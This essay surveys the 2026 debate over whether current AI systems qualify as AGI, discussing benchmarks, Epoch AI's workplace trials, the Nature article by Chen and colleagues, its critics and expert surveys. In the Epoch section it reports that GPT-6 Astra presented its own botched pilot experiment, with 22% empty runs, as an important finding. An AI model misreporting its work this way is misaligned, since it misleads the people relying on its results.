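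At 41.3%, Fable 5.2 therefore probably has broader abilities than any individual person but is far behind all the freelancers combined. Like an exam, the index measures only final performance, not how much practice the system needed to reach it.

The index also leaves out a large part of most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose success becomes clear only later, such as improving a website's search ranking. An AI system could score 100% without ever calming an angry client or finding out that the client wanted something different from what the brief described.

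### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. Its researcher Anson Ho began in February with tasks from his own job, and the models failed all of them. In a larger trial in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, one attempt and no human help.

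Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier requirements. They describe two of the failures:

- Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer in, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.
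- Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still drew a chart crammed with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

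The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is good evidence that benchmarks miss something that matters at work. The complete lack of passes is less informative than it sounds, because if examiners remove each task that AI can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step.

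It is also unclear how well a person would do under the same conditions. Employees often hand in drafts that need revision, get comments and try again. Experienced staff also know what their colleagues like, which is local knowledge more than intelligence. A useful baseline would be a few new employees with the same files, one attempt and nobody to ask.

That baseline might excuse the cluttered chart but not the pilot experiment. Any careful researcher, new or not, should wonder why 22% of the runs came back empty. Astra didn't need to know anything about Epoch to see the problem, and it could read the evidence perfectly well because it was text and numbers.

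### Uneven people and uneven machines

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks the model almost meets this standard but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also says the gaps are no longer simple errors, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 62.4% on the strict vision score, even if the researchers did pick those questions to make models fail.

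An uneven profile can't count against generality by itself, because people's abilities are uneven too. Someone may write brilliantly and be unable to read a map. If we required a high minimum score on every task, hardly anyone would pass. For the same reason, very few people would be above the median on all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties.

The more useful question is whether a weakness can be fixed. Under the learnability standard, a weakness counts against a system only if it remains after the kind of teaching that works for people. A person who is bad at reading maps can usually improve with practice, or at least notice the problem and ask for directions. A deployed model doesn't normally get better at interpreting images through practice, though its developers may improve the next version.

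Some weaknesses also do more damage than others. A system that can't count mugs can pass the picture to another program, just as a model that adds badly can run code. Poor judgement about its own work is much harder to make up for, because the system has to detect a problem before it can get help. The critic in the Remote Labor Index supplied some of that judgement from outside. Later models managing without the critic would be better evidence of general intelligence than a few more points on the counting questions.

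## The dispute over whether current systems already qualify

Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", while Marcus argues that even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that AGI has arrived. Both know much the same test results, and most of the evidence in this dispute is public. An expert's opinion is most useful when the expert has seen evidence that other people haven't, so here the experts' reasons matter more than how many of them are on each side.

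### The argument that AGI is already here

The best-known argument that current systems already qualify is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February 2026. The four academics, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, say the evidence is clear. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their reasoning. They start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they reason from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it even though they are good at arithmetic.

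They then reject four requirements that people often add. Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, lists them:

- **Perfection.** Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialty.
- **Universal mastery.** No individual can do every cognitive task.
- **Similarity to humans.** The brain is only one possible design for a mind.
- **Superintelligence.** A system can be generally intelligent without exceeding human ability.

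With these out of the way, they set out three levels of evidence, each more demanding than the one before:

| Level | What it takes | Do current models reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few humans reach it |

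One problem is that the evidence comes from several systems. For example, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but a Google DeepMind system got the olympiad gold-medal score. AGI Society gives a similar warning about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, while Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* goes further and doubts that "an LLM" is a definite thing, arguing that only branding separates one string of computations from another. An examiner can address both problems by specifying the model, the harness and the stored memory, and counting only what that combination can do.

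### Inference to the best explanation

Chen and colleagues rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for what we observe. We can't observe other people's minds directly, but we credit them with intelligence because it explains how they talk and solve problems. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way. They add that no single test is definitive, "but evidence accumulates".

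Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

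That is correct, but evidence can make a conclusion likely without entailing it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the stronger claim that better benchmark scores are not evidence that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the benchmarks don't cover all of them. This goes too far, because a test that covers only some of the requirements can still provide some evidence that a system meets them all. Similarly, doing well on a driving test that leaves out parking is still some evidence that a candidate can drive.

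Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of weakening the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the kind of standard they prefer. But Legg and Hutter's score depends only on the reward an agent earns, whatever goes on inside it, so their definition gives little support to anyone who argues that behaviour isn't enough.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in a comment on the Daily Nous article. He imagines a look-up table that stores a good reply to every possible message. It could hold any typed conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. For messages of 1,000 characters, using only letters and spaces, the table would need $27^{1000}$ entries, or about $10^{1431}$. The observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms.

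Maudlin says the size of the look-up table doesn't matter, because the example shows that intelligence can't be defined as good behaviour. He is right about the definition, but the size does matter when we judge a real machine, because it rules out a look-up table as an explanation of how the machine answers unfamiliar questions.

He also argues that the inference should use everything we know. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had spent years making convincing fake apples, a glance would no longer be enough. We know that engineers built language models and trained them on human writing, so it isn't bias to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person.

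Bayes' rule shows how much difference this can make. Let $G$ mean that the candidate has general intelligence and $E$ that it passes an exam:

$$\frac{\Pr(G \mid E)}{\Pr(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(G)}{\Pr(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{\Pr(E \mid G)}{\Pr(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Suppose a generally intelligent candidate passes an exam 90% of the time. A person without general intelligence might pass 1% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 90. A machine without it might pass 60% of the time because it has practised on thousands of similar exams, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

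If ten passes were independent, they would multiply the machine's odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. But if practice on exams explains one pass, it may explain the other nine, and in the extreme case ten passes are no better evidence than one. Evidence accumulates quickly only when the tests rule out different explanations. The private ARC-AGI-3 games help because a model can't pass them by remembering textbooks. Astra finished those games seven months after the article appeared, so the argument is now stronger than when Chen and colleagues made it.

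Chen and colleagues answer objections one at a time. Each answer can be reasonable, but the failures taken together are still evidence about a system's abilities and need to be explained. Wide but uneven ability is probably the best explanation for a system that proves theorems and masters new games but miscounts mugs and remembers nothing from last week. This explanation leaves open whether such ability should be called "general intelligence".

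### Four objections and how well the answers work

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections in a short article, and several philosophers complained that the answers were hasty. Four of the objections bear directly on what a test should measure.

**Models have no bodies.** Chen and colleagues reply that we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, answers that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious version of the objection is that an intelligent system has to act on its surroundings and adapt to the results. This requirement seems fair, but a system can meet it without a body, as an agent does when it presses a key in an unfamiliar game and observes what moves.

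Daniel Story also notices that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it "an anthropocentric bias" to expect a machine to do the human tasks that involve movement. They could fix this inconsistency by saying that their scope excludes motor control, though others could still prefer a wider scope.

**Models have no goals of their own.** Chen and colleagues accept that models usually act only when a user gives them a task, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner thinks this dismisses the objection too quickly, because a generally intelligent system might need to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively.

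Choosing a goal is different from working out how to achieve it. An employee who waits for instructions every morning may still be extremely resourceful in carrying them out. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games are told to win but not what winning involves, so the models that finish them must be able to work out intermediate goals. Conner's suggestion that language models are incapable of this in principle now looks doubtful. However, the games do not show that a model would ever start a project on its own.

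**Models learn inefficiently.** Chen and colleagues compare two equally strong chess masters, one who took ten years to reach that level and one who took a single year, and argue that slower learning doesn't mean lower intelligence. This argument works if the test is playing chess, but not under the learnability standard, which requires learning with comparable effort. If both players took up Go, most people would expect the one who learned chess in a year to learn it faster.

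A better answer would be that training a model is slow, but the trained model can learn quickly from new material. The evidence for this was mixed in February and has improved since.

**Models make things up.** Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. This shows that errors alone don't rule out intelligence. But a commenter on Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are likely to be wrong, and doubts that a language model can.

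Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models tended to give confident answers. Such overconfidence is a more serious weakness than making mistakes, because a system that can't detect when it is likely to be wrong also can't detect when it needs help. Researchers could easily repeat the experiment with current models.

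### Whether only people are black boxes

Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and machines altogether in *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April 2026. Vannacci argues that Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes that we can judge only by their outputs, although only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind works, so intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people do. Engineers built language models and know the principle behind them, statistical prediction of the next token. According to Vannacci, that principle already explains the models' behaviour, so we don't need intelligence to explain it. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

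*Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci's longer essay in Italian, accepts that it is often hard to trace how a model reached a particular answer, but says this makes the system complex rather than mysterious.

The weak point is the claim that next-token prediction is a sufficient explanation. Next-token prediction is what training rewarded, which explains very little about how the trained model gets an answer right. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, which helps explain why people have brains but not how anyone proves a theorem. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

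Vannacci's standard is also one that no computer could meet, because a program's mechanism accounts for everything it does and leaves no behaviour for intelligence to explain. But explaining how a system does something doesn't show that it isn't doing it. A calculator, for example, still adds even though we know exactly how it works. Vannacci's reasoning would also require us to stop calling people intelligent if neuroscientists worked out exactly how the brain produces thought.

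### What the surveys measure

In a March 2025 report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) found that 76% of survey respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed this kind of scepticism to "a panel of hundreds" of AI researchers, but the panel that wrote the report had 24 members, and 475 people answered the survey.

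About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. With 150 to 260 respondents, chance could shift the figure by five to seven percentage points either way, which would still leave a clear majority. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose the questions about it.

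Even a perfect sample wouldn't tell us whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is AGI, for three reasons:

1. The question concerned a method. If a company reached AGI by scaling and some new technique together, the 76% could all have been right.
2. It asked for a forecast. The respondents were judging what future systems would do, and couldn't examine any system released after they answered.
3. It depended on what each person meant by AGI. Someone who requires a robot that can do housework and someone who only requires a good remote worker could expect identical progress and give opposite answers.

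Newer surveys don't fill the gap. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey published in November favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold this policy view whether or not current systems qualify as AGI.

In April and May 2026, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters was given a definition of AGI before answering. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, AGI had to outperform top-tenth experts across non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median forecast was 2050. The panel clearly didn't think that the systems of that spring qualified, but it used a much higher standard than Chen and colleagues, who require only what an individual human can do. It also answered before Astra's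 release.

After that release in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Because Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, it should be judged on his argument and not on his word. But AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold, so there is little argument to examine. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had made the same claim earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents as evidence.

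### Moving the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Béchard makes this charge in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarises one of his arguments, that an observer from 1995 might consider today's AI superhuman.

An observer from 1995 would probably be astonished by a fluent machine, but their first impression would be a poor test of its general intelligence, because they would assume it had the other abilities that fluent people have. After working with it for a month, they might notice that it had to reread its notes to identify them.

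The sceptics, in turn, accuse their opponents of changing the meaning of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that some accounts now equate AGI with high benchmark scores or economically useful work, and leave out the flexibility the term originally implied. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, agrees that the meaning has shifted, and notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago.

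A changed standard isn't always a dodge, as the history of chess programs shows. We need a way to distinguish a critic who has found a fault in the test from one who just dislikes the result. A fair rule would have three parts:

1. Before the test, both sides write down which system will take it, under what conditions, and what a pass and a failure would each show.
2. Anyone who later wants to discount the result names a specific fault, along with some other result that we should expect if the fault is real.
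3. Someone checks for that other result, and the objection stands or falls with it.

Critics of chess as a test of general intelligence meet this standard. They argued that chess programs succeed by a method that works only for chess, which implies that the programs should be useless for other tasks, and they were. OpenAI also met the standard when it disputed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. It blamed a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, and the score nearly tripled when the company fixed the harness.

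Marcus's record is better than his critics suggest. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, called the model a genuine advance but not proof of AGI, and predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Epoch then found that Astra and five other models all failed to do its staff's work to the required standard. The result supports his prediction, though Epoch had left out some tasks that AI could already do.

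His objection to the Riemann proof, that a mathematician had to guide the work, also reflects a view he already held. He and his co-authors had written that models depend heavily on people to set, evaluate and correct their tasks. By the same reasoning, he should give more credit to the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which seems to have needed much less human guidance.

Another of their objections is weaker now. They dismissed AI solutions to some of Erdős's problems partly on the grounds that a problem can stay open just because few people have worked on it, but many people have worked on the Riemann hypothesis. They also said that these solutions mainly recombined existing techniques, and mathematicians are still working out whether the Riemann proof did more than that.

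Marcus has also taken the first step of the rule. At the end of 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of them. Because he agreed to the tasks in advance, he will find it hard to dismiss them as irrelevant if one system completes eight.

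The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, skipped the first step when it ended its October list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee points out that nobody can grade this prediction, although the report grades its other forecasts unusually strictly. It scored its ten predictions from the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and it requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

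### Facts and words

We can tell whether two people disagree about the facts by asking each to predict how a particular system will do on a particular task. If their predictions differ, a test can show who is right. If they make the same predictions and still disagree about whether the system is AGI, they disagree about what "AGI" means.

| Question | Fact or word? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
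| Did the system pass by recalling its training text? | Fact | Private tests on new material |
| Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | Fact | Comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy |
| Can it keep a new skill for months? | Fact | Retesting it later |
| Do "cognitive tasks" include controlling a body? | Word | A decision about scope |
| Must it learn from as little text as a person? | Word | A decision about the standard, since both sides accept that models read far more |
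| Must it match one adult or all of humanity's specialists? | Word | A decision about the human baseline |

The experts Musser interviewed disagree mostly about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because a user could ask them about anything. On this view, AGI has existed for several years. The AI researcher Joscha Bach replies that a truly intelligent system would learn much better than humans do from much less text. Both presumably accept that language models were trained on an enormous amount of text, so no experiment on Astra would settle their disagreement.

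Agüera y Arcas is right that a system can be general without being brilliant. But a system that answers every question badly is general only in that it will attempt anything, so a useful definition also needs a minimum level of performance.

Others reject the term "general intelligence". The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that there is no such thing, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the article's question may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, so their conclusion is conditional. Chen told Johnson that if individual humans have general intelligence,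 current models do too. Gopnik could accept that claim and still deny that either humans or models have general intelligence.

Some complaints could be about either the facts or the meaning of words. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. To make this a factual claim, he would have to describe something a system with that spark could do and Astra can't.
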